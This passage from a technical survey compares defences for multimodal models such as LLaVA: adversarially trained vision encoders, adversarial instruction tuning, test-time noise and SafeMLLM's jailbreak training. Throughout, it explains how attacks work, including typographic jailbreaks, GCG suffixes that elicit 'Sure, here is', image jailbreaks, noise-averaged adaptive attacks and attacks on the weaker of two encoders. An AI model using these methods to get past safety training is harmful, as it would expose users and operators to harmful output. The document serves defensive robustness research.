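An outside comparison by Cui and colleagues gives less reason to expect large gains from captions. They put the encoders into LLaVA and attacked them with perturbations of 2/255. QT-AFT scored 71.3 on COCO and FARE 70.1, but FARE scored higher on Flickr30k and on both question-answering datasets. TRAG, which needs only class names, scored 73.5 on COCO and beat FARE by 0.4 points on VQA-v2.

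Text does not seem able to replace FARE's term entirely either. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, whose basic form trains on attacked images with CLIP's own loss for matching images to texts. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, FARE and an AdvFLYP encoder trained on the same captioned images, and the AdvFLYP encoder also had terms to keep it near the original. FARE classified 30.1% of attacked images correctly, and AdvFLYP 29.0%.

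QT-AFT and DAFT take only slightly longer to train than FARE. On a small encoder, Cui and colleagues measured 3.0 hours for FARE and 3.3 for QT-AFT, not counting the time needed to caption every ImageNet photograph. Wang and colleagues found that each training step took 2% longer with DAFT than with FARE. The greater drawback is that the developer needs a good caption for every training image, whereas FARE can use any collection of images.

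### Why readable attacks get through

FARE's main limit is that its loss does not target attacks that use unperturbed images. A FigStep image, which shows its request as printed text, counts as a clean image x. If training has succeeded on images like it, φ(x) is close to $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. The projector and language model then receive nearly the same vectors as they would from the original CLIP, so LLaVA will comply if it complied before.

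A larger perturbation budget would not help, because it would only add more versions of the image to the training with the same target. That target is the embedding of the clean image, which already encodes the harmful request. Training would make the request harder to erase with noise, because the loss pulls the embedding of a noisy FigStep image towards that of the clean one. To block the attack through the encoder, a developer would have to give such images a different target, which requires some way of marking them as harmful. Captions cannot do this, since an accurate caption of a FigStep image repeats the request.

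The theorem likewise implies that if an attacked image's embedding stays close to the original, the image's similarity to every text, including the harmful one, also stays close to its original value. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) links the success of typographic attacks to this alignment between image and text embeddings.

*Dyslexify* (2025) shows that written words in an image reach CLIP's class token, the vector that FARE preserves. Particular attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, carry the words' content there in the later layers of the encoder. Switching these heads off improved accuracy by up to 22% on ImageNet photographs with misleading words added, and reduced it by less than one point on ordinary ones. FARE's loss discourages any such change because it penalises the encoder for losing information that the original class token contained.

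This argument applies to an encoder that has learned its task perfectly, and a real one may behave differently. FARE trained on ImageNet, which contains few pages of text, and the large drop on TextVQA suggests that FARE-4 reads worse than the original CLIP. That could accidentally weaken some typographic attacks, but it would also make the model less useful to people who need it to read. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of typographic attacks, cites a study in which an encoder trained adversarially from the start made LLaVA more robust to them. In *SCAM*'s own experiment, however, one encoder resisted misleading words better than the usual CLIP when tested alone, but a LLaVA model built on it was no more robust.

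## Adversarial pre-training and end-to-end training

FARE fits into an existing model because its training keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. This also limits how much it can protect the model, since the old encoder has almost no resistance to attacks. Alternatively, developers can use adversarial images from the start of image-text training, when there are no old embeddings to preserve, and then train the projector and language model around the new encoder. This takes far more computation than FARE, but the resulting models are much more robust, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

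### Training CLIP on attacked images from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an encoder called ΔCLIP in this way. CLIP normally learns from batches of images with captions, and its loss falls as each image's embedding becomes more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions. ΔCLIP has the same loss, but an attack changes the images first. For image i, the part of the loss that compares the image with the captions is

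$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_k))/\tau}}$$

Here f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, $x_i$ the image, $\delta_i$ its perturbation and $y_i$ its caption. The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images. Apart from τ, the formula is TeCoA's with real captions in place of the 1,000 class phrases.

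In a batch of two images with τ set to 0.1, the first image might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other caption. The fraction is then $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2}) ≈ 0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.25, the fraction falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.85. The developer then adjusts the image encoder to bring the loss on the attacked image back down.

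The text encoder had already learned from clean data and stayed fixed. The image encoder learned from DataComp-1B, roughly a billion captioned images from the web, using model-written captions half the time. To save computation, most of the training used small images and short attacks. The encoder processed 5.12 billion images at 112 × 112 pixels with two steps of PGD, 512 million at 224 × 224 with three steps, and 128 million at 336 × 336 with four. Perturbations were limited to 4/255, rising to 8/255 for the largest images. The total is more than 2,000 times the number of images FARE processes in its two passes over ImageNet. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

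ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the original CLIP's 76.6%. Under an attack of 4/255 it scored 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA-4 and 35.4% for FARE-4. The differences were much larger on some other datasets, such as photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE-4 scored 12.7%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet, and the car results fit that explanation. But training on a billion web images did not prepare ΔCLIP well for the satellite images of EuroSAT, where it scored 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, compared with 11.1% under attack for FARE-4.

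ΔCLIP is about twice the size of the encoder in FARE and takes larger images, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the training method.

### Adding attacks to instruction tuning

The "double" in the title refers to a further round of adversarial training inside LLaVA. During instruction tuning, LLaVA's second training stage, the model learns to predict each token of the correct answer from the image, the question and the tokens before it. In the adversarial version, PGD perturbs the image to make the correct tokens less likely. The model then learns to predict those tokens from the perturbed image.

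Wang, Xie and colleagues trained one model with attacks of 4/255 and another with 8/255, called Δ²LLaVA-4 and Δ²LLaVA-8 here. ΔLLaVA has the same encoder but ordinary instruction tuning. The attacks in their test follow the sequence that Schlarmann and colleagues designed for FARE:

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, 4/255 | VQA-v2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
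| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. With ordinary instruction tuning, ΔLLaVA scores nearly twice as high as FARE-4 on captions at 4/255, and its clean scores are close to or above those of the original. Adversarial instruction tuning adds a few points in most columns. Its largest gain is on VQA-v2 at 8/255, where Δ²LLaVA-8 scores 11.3 points higher than ΔLLaVA, but the same model loses 11.5 points on clean captions. ΔCLIP's pre-training ended with attacks at 8/255, so that budget is not new to any of these models.

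Targeted attacks at 16/255 use larger perturbations than those used in training, and an adversarially trained encoder alone helped surprisingly little against them. The test used the six target strings from the FARE experiments, with ten images for each. The attacker got the exact string from LLaVA with the original CLIP in every attempt, from FARE-4 in 65.0% of attempts and from ΔLLaVA in 55.0%. Adversarial instruction tuning cut this to 20.0% for Δ²LLaVA-4 and 3.3% for Δ²LLaVA-8. The extra training therefore seems to matter most when the attacker tries to control the language model's output with a large perturbation. With only 60 attempts per model, the exact percentages are uncertain.

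An attack's success rate can also be low because the model makes little use of the image. TeCoA-4 produced the target string in only 26.7% of attempts at 16/255, but its captions were already poor at 4/255, scoring 65.2 compared with 121.1 for ΔLLaVA. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore report caption quality alongside the success rate.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also noticed that when faint noise no longer worked against the Δ²LLaVA models, perturbations of 16/255 began to look like parts of the target text. Adversarial training may therefore push attackers towards typographic attacks, which it does not address. They suggest training on typographic images as well, but did not try it.

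### A linear test for choosing an encoder

Training LLaVA around an encoder is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which encoders are worth the effort. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, propose a cheap test. They take a robust encoder $\phi_r$, keep it fixed, and train a single matrix W to map its embeddings onto those of the original CLIP encoder $\phi_c$:

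$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \underset{x}{\mathrm{average}}\left[1 - \cos\left(\phi_c(x),\, W\phi_r(x)\right)\right]$$

The appendix describes the same procedure with squared distance instead of cosine, so it is unclear which loss produced the results. Once W is trained, $W\phi_r(x)$ can replace CLIP's image embedding in zero-shot classification. Malik and colleagues then attack the images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and measure how many the combined encoder still classifies correctly.

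A matrix can transform an embedding, but it cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. If an encoder gives two kinds of bird the same vector, they will still share a vector after any W is applied. Good accuracy therefore shows that the encoder's embeddings already contain much of the information CLIP uses to connect images with words, in a form that a simple projector can extract. If accuracy stays good under attack, the perturbation has not removed this information.

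The candidates included two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Both were trained first on attacked web images and captions, then on attacked ImageNet photographs. The other candidates were smaller networks trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which the AdvXL encoders correctly classified between 40% and 85% of attacked images across six datasets. The smaller encoders classified less than 60% correctly on every dataset.

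The test correctly predicted how the encoders would rank in LLaVA, but the evidence is limited. Of the adversarially trained encoders in the test, Malik and colleagues put only AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and the much smaller ViT-B/16 into LLaVA. Both AdvXL encoders clearly beat ViT-B/16, but this does not show that the test could rank encoders of similar quality.

### How the encoders compare inside LLaVA

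For the main comparison, Malik and colleagues ran both of LLaVA's training stages with each encoder, which stayed frozen throughout. Stage 1 trains only the projector. Stage 2 trains the projector and adapts the language model with LoRA, a common way to save memory that keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

They retrained FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP on 336 × 336 pixel images to match LLaVA's usual resolution. They also tested AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which were adversarially pre-trained on web images and captions but not later trained on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, so it is a fairer comparison than ΔCLIP.

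Each model faced two attacks. One was 100 steps of APGD against a single correct caption or answer. The stronger "ensemble" attack is the multi-stage sequence from the FARE experiments. The table gives average caption scores over COCO and Flickr30k and average accuracy over four question sets, with 500 images from each:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack, 8/255 | Captions, ensemble, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, ensemble, 8/255 |
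|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.09 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.03 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.18 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.26 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.93 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.39 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.57 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

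AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 96% of the original's clean caption score and does more than three times as well as FARE-4 under the ensemble attack. The remaining difference between the two models is the pre-training, since network size cannot explain the gap and FARE-4 went through the same two stages of retraining the language model around the encoder.

Malik and colleagues conclude that scale is not enough without training on attacked images *with text*. Their evidence does not establish this, because their example of robust training without text, ViT-B/16, is also much smaller and saw far fewer images. Any of these differences could explain its poor scores. Comparing AdvXLCLIP-L with the larger AdvXL encoders does suggest that adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet does harm after web-scale training. The effect is strongest on TextVQA, whose questions are about written words. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 39.0%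 there on clean images, close to the original CLIP's 42.9%, while AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G scored 21.0% and 22.6%.

The scores in the table also depend heavily on the attack. With the same budget, FARE-4 keeps a caption score of 39.0 under the single attack but only 13.03 under the ensemble. Sim-CLIP, which beat FARE-4 in its developers' tests, scores lower in every column here. However, its scores match those in *Robust-LLaVA* to two decimals, so they may come from the earlier experiment instead of the retrained encoder. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO, which trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs over those that attacks produce. It improved on FARE-4 for both clean and attacked images but had similar limits under the ensemble attack.

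*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing et al., 2024) offers a partial explanation for why robustness survives two stages of ordinary training on clean images. In its mathematical analysis of two-layer networks, adversarial training makes each hidden unit respond to one or a few features of the input, while ordinary training can leave units open to attack. Once the units are "purified" in this way, clean training on a later task is enough for robustness there. Networks like CLIP have many more layers, so the result supports the general idea without proving it for LLaVA.

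### Adversarial instruction tuning needs a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues also added attacks to Stage 2, using three steps of PGD at 4/255 and keeping the encoder frozen. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the caption score under the ensemble attack from 41.57 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Using five steps instead of three gave a lower caption score of 42.7.

The reported average clean caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. However, the clean scores listed for the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average only 88.8, so the drop may be larger than reported. A bigger encoder, AdvXLCLIP-H, achieves about the same protection on captions without adversarial instruction tuning. With ordinary instruction tuning, it averages 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 under the ensemble attack. The case for adversarial instruction tuning therefore rests mostly on question answering.

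The same training made LLaVA worse when its encoder was the original CLIP. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under the ensemble attack, Malik and colleagues report averages of zero for both tasks. The individual scores on COCO and Flickr30k are 1.26 and 0.38, but the protection is still negligible. Even against the single attack at 4/255, the budget used in training, the caption score dropped from 9.6 to 3.3. Wang, Xie and colleagues got a similar result and describe "a completely crashed model".

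The likely reason is that the attack destroys visual information before it reaches the language model. In the FARE experiments, an attack of 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embeddings about eleven times as far, in mean squared distance, as those of FARE-4. During adversarial instruction tuning, the language model receives these displaced embeddings with the correct answer. If they contain little information about the image, the model can lower its loss only by relying less on the image and more on which answers are common, which would also make its answers about clean images worse. Malik and colleagues say more generally that the training can destabilise the connection between images and language.

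Malik and colleagues found that unfreezing the encoder reduced robustness, even when the encoder was already robust. When they updated AdvXLCLIP-L during adversarial instruction tuning, clean scores rose slightly, but the caption score under the ensemble attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.57 it had without adversarial instruction tuning. The short training on LLaVA's small dataset apparently overwrote some of what the encoder had learned from web-scale adversarial pre-training. Also adding attacks to Stage 1 did not prevent this, since unfreezing the encoder then lowered the score from 42.0 to 36.8.

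The Δ²LLaVA models in *Double Visual Defense* improved even though their encoder was being trained, which appears to contradict this result. But the encoder's learning rate was only a twentieth of the normal rate. Small updates may be safe when larger ones are not, but neither team compared different rates.

Another approach is to give LLaVA two encoders, the original CLIP for clean images and a robust one for protection. *Robust-LLaVA* reports an experiment with AdvXL-G as the robust encoder. Adding CLIP raised the clean COCO score from 110.4 to 125.9, but the score under a single attack of 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker needs to attack only the weaker encoder, because the language model receives vectors from both.

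### Tests outside the training conditions

FARE-4, the AdvXL encoders and the adversarially tuned LLaVA were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the 8/255 scores in the encoder table test them at twice that budget. At 8/255, the tuned LLaVA loses half of its COCO score, falling from 112.8 to 56.2, whereas FARE-4 loses over 80%. The protection extends beyond the training budget but declines steadily.

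**Other attack algorithms.** Malik and colleagues also tested the tuned model against C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss from PGD, and against a variant that makes smoother perturbations. At 8/255, the results were similar to those for APGD. But Malik and colleagues report only the average of clean and attacked performance, which makes any difference between attacks look smaller.

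**Targeted attacks.** In *Robust-LLaVA*, 75 attempts per model at 8/255 to force one of three strings produced no successes against AdvXL-G, two against Sim-CLIP and nine (12%) against FARE-4. Captions also stayed accurate with AdvXL-G, scoring 109.6 compared with 53.9 for FARE-4. In the 2026 experiments, the AdvXLCLIP-L models also suppressed targeted attacks, but attacks on FARE-4 were "largely successful" at 8/255. FARE-4 did much worse than in *Robust-LLaVA*, perhaps partly because the larger images give the attacker more pixels to change.

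Attacks do much less damage when they are computed against a different image encoder. Images computed against LLaVA with AdvXL-H at 8/255 lowered the COCO score of LLaVA with AdvXL-G from 110.4 to 95.1, while images computed against AdvXL-G itself lowered it to 46.6. Images computed against the original CLIP only lowered it to 109.8. All the models used the same language model, so Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely determines whether an attack transfers.

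Training against attacks did not make the encoders robust to bad weather or poor photography. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity and measured the percentage by which scores fell between the mildest and most severe levels. On COCO, AdvXLCLIP-L lost less than FARE-4 for every corruption except low contrast, but the original CLIP lost the least of all five encoders for nine of the 15. In fog, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE-4. At low contrast, it fell by 31% with CLIP and by about 94% or more with every robust encoder. With random noise, AdvXLCLIP-L lost about as much as CLIP, while FARE-4 lost more than half of its score. Under JPEG compression, every robust encoder lost less than CLIP.

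**White-box jailbreaks.** None of these models had any training against jailbreaks. For this test, the attacker optimised an image to make LLaVA produce 66 derogatory sentences and then paired it with about 1,200 prompts chosen to bring out toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify counted how many of the answers were toxic:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic answers, 16/255 | Toxic answers, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
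| Original CLIP | 573 | 541 |
| FARE-4 | 274 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 261 |

At 16/255, all the robust encoders reduce the number of toxic answers, with modest differences between them. At 128/255, where the change to the image is very visible, FARE-4 does worse than the original CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L still halves the number of toxic answers. Malik and colleagues also list counts for 64/255, but these match the counts that *Robust-LLaVA* gives for 128/255, and the row for AdvXLCLIP-L matches an older row for AdvXL-H. It is therefore unclear which budget and encoder these counts describe.

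The best model still gave toxic answers to more than a fifth of the prompts. The table does not include results for clean images, so it is unclear how many of these answers the model would have given without an attack. Toxic completions are also only one kind of jailbreak, and the test does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

*Robust-LLaVA* tests HADES, a black-box attack that puts harmful words into an image and adds a generated harmful picture. The attack succeeded in 62.4% of cases with the original CLIP, 55.9% with FARE-4, 48.1% with AdvXL-G and 45.4% with AdvXL-H. The AdvXL reduction is sizeable for an attack so different from the training, although nearly half of the attempts still worked. Poor reading of text in images may explain some of the reduction, because the AdvXL encoders do badly on TextVQA. It cannot explain all of it, because Sim-CLIP reads about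 as badly and the attack still succeeded in 55.8% of cases. AdvXLCLIP-L reads much better than any of these encoders, so it might be more vulnerable, but no HADES results exist for it.

Both main papers measured perturbations only by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel. They did not test adversarial patches, perturbations limited in ℓ2 or ℓ1 (the sum of all changes), or the typographic jailbreaks in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Evidence from plain image encoders is mixed. The largest AdvXL model, trained under ℓ∞, classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. According to figures that Wang, Li and colleagues published with their code, its accuracy was 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. However, *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found that CLIP encoders with adversarial fine-tuning remained vulnerable to patches and ℓ2 perturbations. It is still unknown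 whether web-scale pre-training protects a complete multimodal model against either.

### Random noise at test time

A developer who lacks the resources for any of this training can try adding random noise to each image before the model processes it. When Malik and colleagues did this with the original CLIP-based LLaVA, its scores under attack rose from nearly zero to levels comparable to those of robust models, and its scores on clean images hardly changed.

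Random noise can weaken an attack because an adversarial image gets its wrong embedding from a specific pattern of tiny changes, which the noise disrupts. An ordinary photograph with some grain on it keeps nearly the same embedding, because CLIP saw a great variety of images in training. Malik and colleagues measured the effect of noise on the vectors that leave the projector. Without noise, attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with their clean versions. Enough noise raised the similarity to 0.71, moving the vectors back towards the correct ones. With the adversarially tuned AdvXLCLIP-L model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it, since there was much less error to correct.

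An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Instead of attacking a single image, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \underset{n}{\mathrm{average}}\; L(x + \delta + n)$$

Here n is random noise, and each attack step averages the loss over several samples of it, a technique called expectation over transformation. Malik and colleagues added this to their ensemble attack, with noise that covered the range used by the defence, but the defence's noise still improved LLaVA's scores substantially.

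Malik and colleagues nevertheless warn that the gain does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, who knows the whole defence. The encoder is as fragile as before, and the noise only makes its weaknesses harder to exploit. If the attacker could predict the noise, x + n would be a fixed image, and the attack would be as easy as without the defence. Even if the noise is truly random, the attacker can use more samples, more steps or a loss aimed directly at the encoder to find a perturbation that survives it. They give no scores for such an attack, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain. They recommend noise as a practical defence against attackers who do not know how the system processes its images.

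Changing the prompt helps much less. In *Robust-LLaVA*, a warning that the image might be adversarial raised the original model's COCO score at 8/255 only from 1.95 to 3.13. An unrelated sentence about clouds over a forgotten city had the same effect. With AdvXL-G, the same sentence raised the score from 46.6 to 58.2, while the warning raised it to 54.5. The content of the warning seems to matter little. Any new words before the question may weaken an attack computed for the original prompt, but an attacker who knew the new prompt could compute another.

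## SafeMLLM: training against jailbreaks simulated in the token embeddings

A robust encoder makes it harder to control a model through noise in an image, but it does not teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, therefore left the vision encoder unchanged. Their method, SafeMLLM, searches for perturbations that make the model agree to harmful requests, then trains the projector and language model to refuse despite them. A later version appeared in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

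### Earlier training against text jailbreaks

SafeMLLM builds on adversarial training for text-only models. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model against an attack called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A full GCG attack for every training example would take far too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. In each round, the developer picks eight of them, strengthens their attacks with five GCG steps and updates the model. One loss lowers the probability of the harmful opening, another raises that of a fixed refusal, and a third trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

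GCG succeeded in 5.9% of cases against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the slow search over tokens with an attack on their embeddings. Their method, CAT, moves each token's embedding in the harmful request by 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The gradient shows how to change every number in the embeddings at once, as it does for pixels, so ten steps are enough. The resulting vectors match no tokens, so no user could type them, but models trained against them also resisted typed attacks, including GCG and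 PAIR. The training took 299 times less computation than R2D2.

### Two matrices instead of an image and a suffix

Someone attacking LLaVA can change the image as well as the text. Yin and colleagues rejected the most direct defence, optimising an adversarial image and an adversarial text suffix together in each round of training, because it takes too much computation. Every step on the image has to go through the vision encoder, and finding the suffix requires a search over the whole vocabulary.

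SafeMLLM instead inserts vectors directly into the language model's input. The input then has three parts, in this order:

$$P^h,\; x,\; P^t$$

Here x is the text of the harmful request. $P^h$ is a matrix of eight vectors placed where an image would normally go, and $P^t$ is a matrix of eight vectors placed where an attacker would add a suffix. The attack step uses no image. Both matrices start as embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, and the attack adjusts every number in them by gradient descent.

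This simulated attacker is stronger than a real one because $P^h$ can contain any vectors the search reaches, whereas a real image can produce only those that the encoder and projector can output. The method sets no perturbation budget, so only the number and size of the steps limit the change. The simulated attacker is weaker in that $P^h$ has only eight vectors, while a real image gives LLaVA 576.

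To see what the shortcut costs in protection, Yin and colleagues trained one version of SafeMLLM with a real adversarial image in place of $P^h$. They trained another with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the image and text vectors at several layers inside the language model. They then attacked each trained model with ImgJP, an image jailbreak:

| LLaVA-1.5 | Perturbation in training | Seconds per round | ImgJP success (%) |
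|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Real image | 84.4 | 5 |
| 7B | LAT | 55.7 | 10 |
| 7B | SafeMLLM | 20.7 | 6 |
| 13B | Real image | 263.6 | 0 |
| 13B | LAT | 192.4 | 3 |
| 13B | SafeMLLM | 38.7 | 0 |

SafeMLLM protects about as well as training on real images and is four to seven times faster, so the main advantage of attacking embeddings is speed.

### What the attack step optimises

For each harmful request, GPT-4 Turbo writes a short affirmative opening c, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial for...", and a short refusal r. The opening contains no harmful instructions, so nobody has to write dangerous material for the training set. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to vary the wording so that the model being trained would not learn to avoid or repeat a single phrase.

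The first part of the attack is the target loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and the sum runs over a batch of N = 4 requests. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to agree. All four requests share the same two matrices, so the attack has to find vectors that work for harmful requests in general.

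Making agreement more likely may not be enough, because the model will still refuse if refusal remains more likely. The attack could also push down the probability of the refusal directly, but Yin and colleagues warn that this can make the model produce meaningless text. They add a contrastive loss, which compares the two replies:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma(d_n), \quad d_n = \log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

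The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference d is negative when the refusal is more likely and positive when agreement is more likely:

| d | Relative probability | −log σ(d) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Refusal is 7.4 times as likely as agreement | 2.13 |
| 0 | Both are equally likely | 0.69 |
| 2 | Agreement is 7.4 times as likely as refusal | 0.13 |

Raising d from −2 to 0 lowers the loss by 1.43, but raising d from 0 to 2 lowers it by only 0.57. The contrastive loss therefore has the strongest effect while the model is still more likely to refuse, and little effect once the model is clearly more likely to agree.

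However, this loss depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities. If they are −10 for agreement and −12 for refusal, d is 2. If they are −100 and −102, d is still 2, although the model is now extremely unlikely to give either reply. The target loss rules this out by rewarding a high probability for the affirmative opening itself. The full attack loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}}$$

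with λ set to 0.1. The attack takes 40 gradient steps on the two matrices while the model's weights stay fixed.

### The update step

The developer then fixes the two matrices and trains the model to refuse the same requests. The defence loss is the attack loss with the two replies swapped:

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma(-d_n)$$

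If the attack raises d to 2 for a request, the contrastive part of the defence loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.13. If the attack fails and d stays at −2, it is 0.13. The contrastive part therefore gives more weight to requests where the attack worked.

A model could make this loss small by refusing everything. To prevent that, each round also includes four ordinary examples, each with a real image I, a question q and a correct answer y:

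$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid I_j, q_j)$$

H is 4, and the examples come from a pool of 500 from LLaVA's instruction data. The developer lowers the sum of $L_{\text{def}}$ and $L_{\text{utility}}$ by adjusting small LoRA matrices in the projector and language model. The next round begins with four new requests and two new perturbation matrices, which the attack optimises against the updated model.

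Yin and colleagues ran 250 rounds with a pool of 100 harmful questions, and each question came up ten times on average. Training took about four hours on one GPU, compared with 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2.

### Results against six attacks

The experiments cover the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and six attacks. In the four white-box attacks, the attacker has the weights of the defended model:

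- ImgJP optimises one image to make the model agree to harmful requests.
- VAA optimises one image to make toxic sentences more likely, as in Malik and colleagues' toxicity test.
- GCG optimises one text suffix of 32 tokens.
- AutoDAN rewrites a readable jailbreak prompt for each request, using a genetic algorithm that swaps in synonyms.

ImgJP and VAA could change the pixels without limit. The two black-box attacks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, put harmful words in the image. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and counted an answer as harmful only if it gave real content, not just a promise to help.

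The table shows average attack success rates (%). VLGuard, the safety fine-tuning dataset from Zong and colleagues, has its own columns because they released trained models only for LLaVA.

| Attack | Original, six models | R2D2, six models | CAT, six models | SafeMLLM, six models | Original, LLaVA only | VLGuard, LLaVA only | SafeMLLM, LLaVA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 3.0 |
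| VAA | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 48.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 0.5 |
| FigStep | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With SafeMLLM, the attack never succeeded in 30 of the 36 model-attack pairs. The highest attack success rate was 6%, for ImgJP against the 7B LLaVA.

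VLGuard stops FigStep almost completely but does little against ImgJP. On the 7B LLaVA, ImgJP succeeded more often with VLGuard (88%) than without it (75%). A likely reason is that VLGuard trains the model on a fixed set of examples. FigStep uses a standard kind of image that the learned refusals happen to cover, but an ImgJP attacker can use the gradient to search for an image they don't cover. Yin and colleagues conclude that VLGuard cannot defend against white-box attacks, but their VAA results are an exception, since VLGuard cut that attack's success rate from 48.8% to 8.8%.

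The text-only methods, R2D2 and CAT, substantially reduced the success of all four white-box attacks, including the two that use images, but they were less reliable against FigStep. R2D2 barely changed FigStep's success rate on LLaVA, from 43% to 41%. CAT lowered it to 17%, but on the 7B MiniGPT-4, FigStep succeeded slightly more often with CAT than without it.

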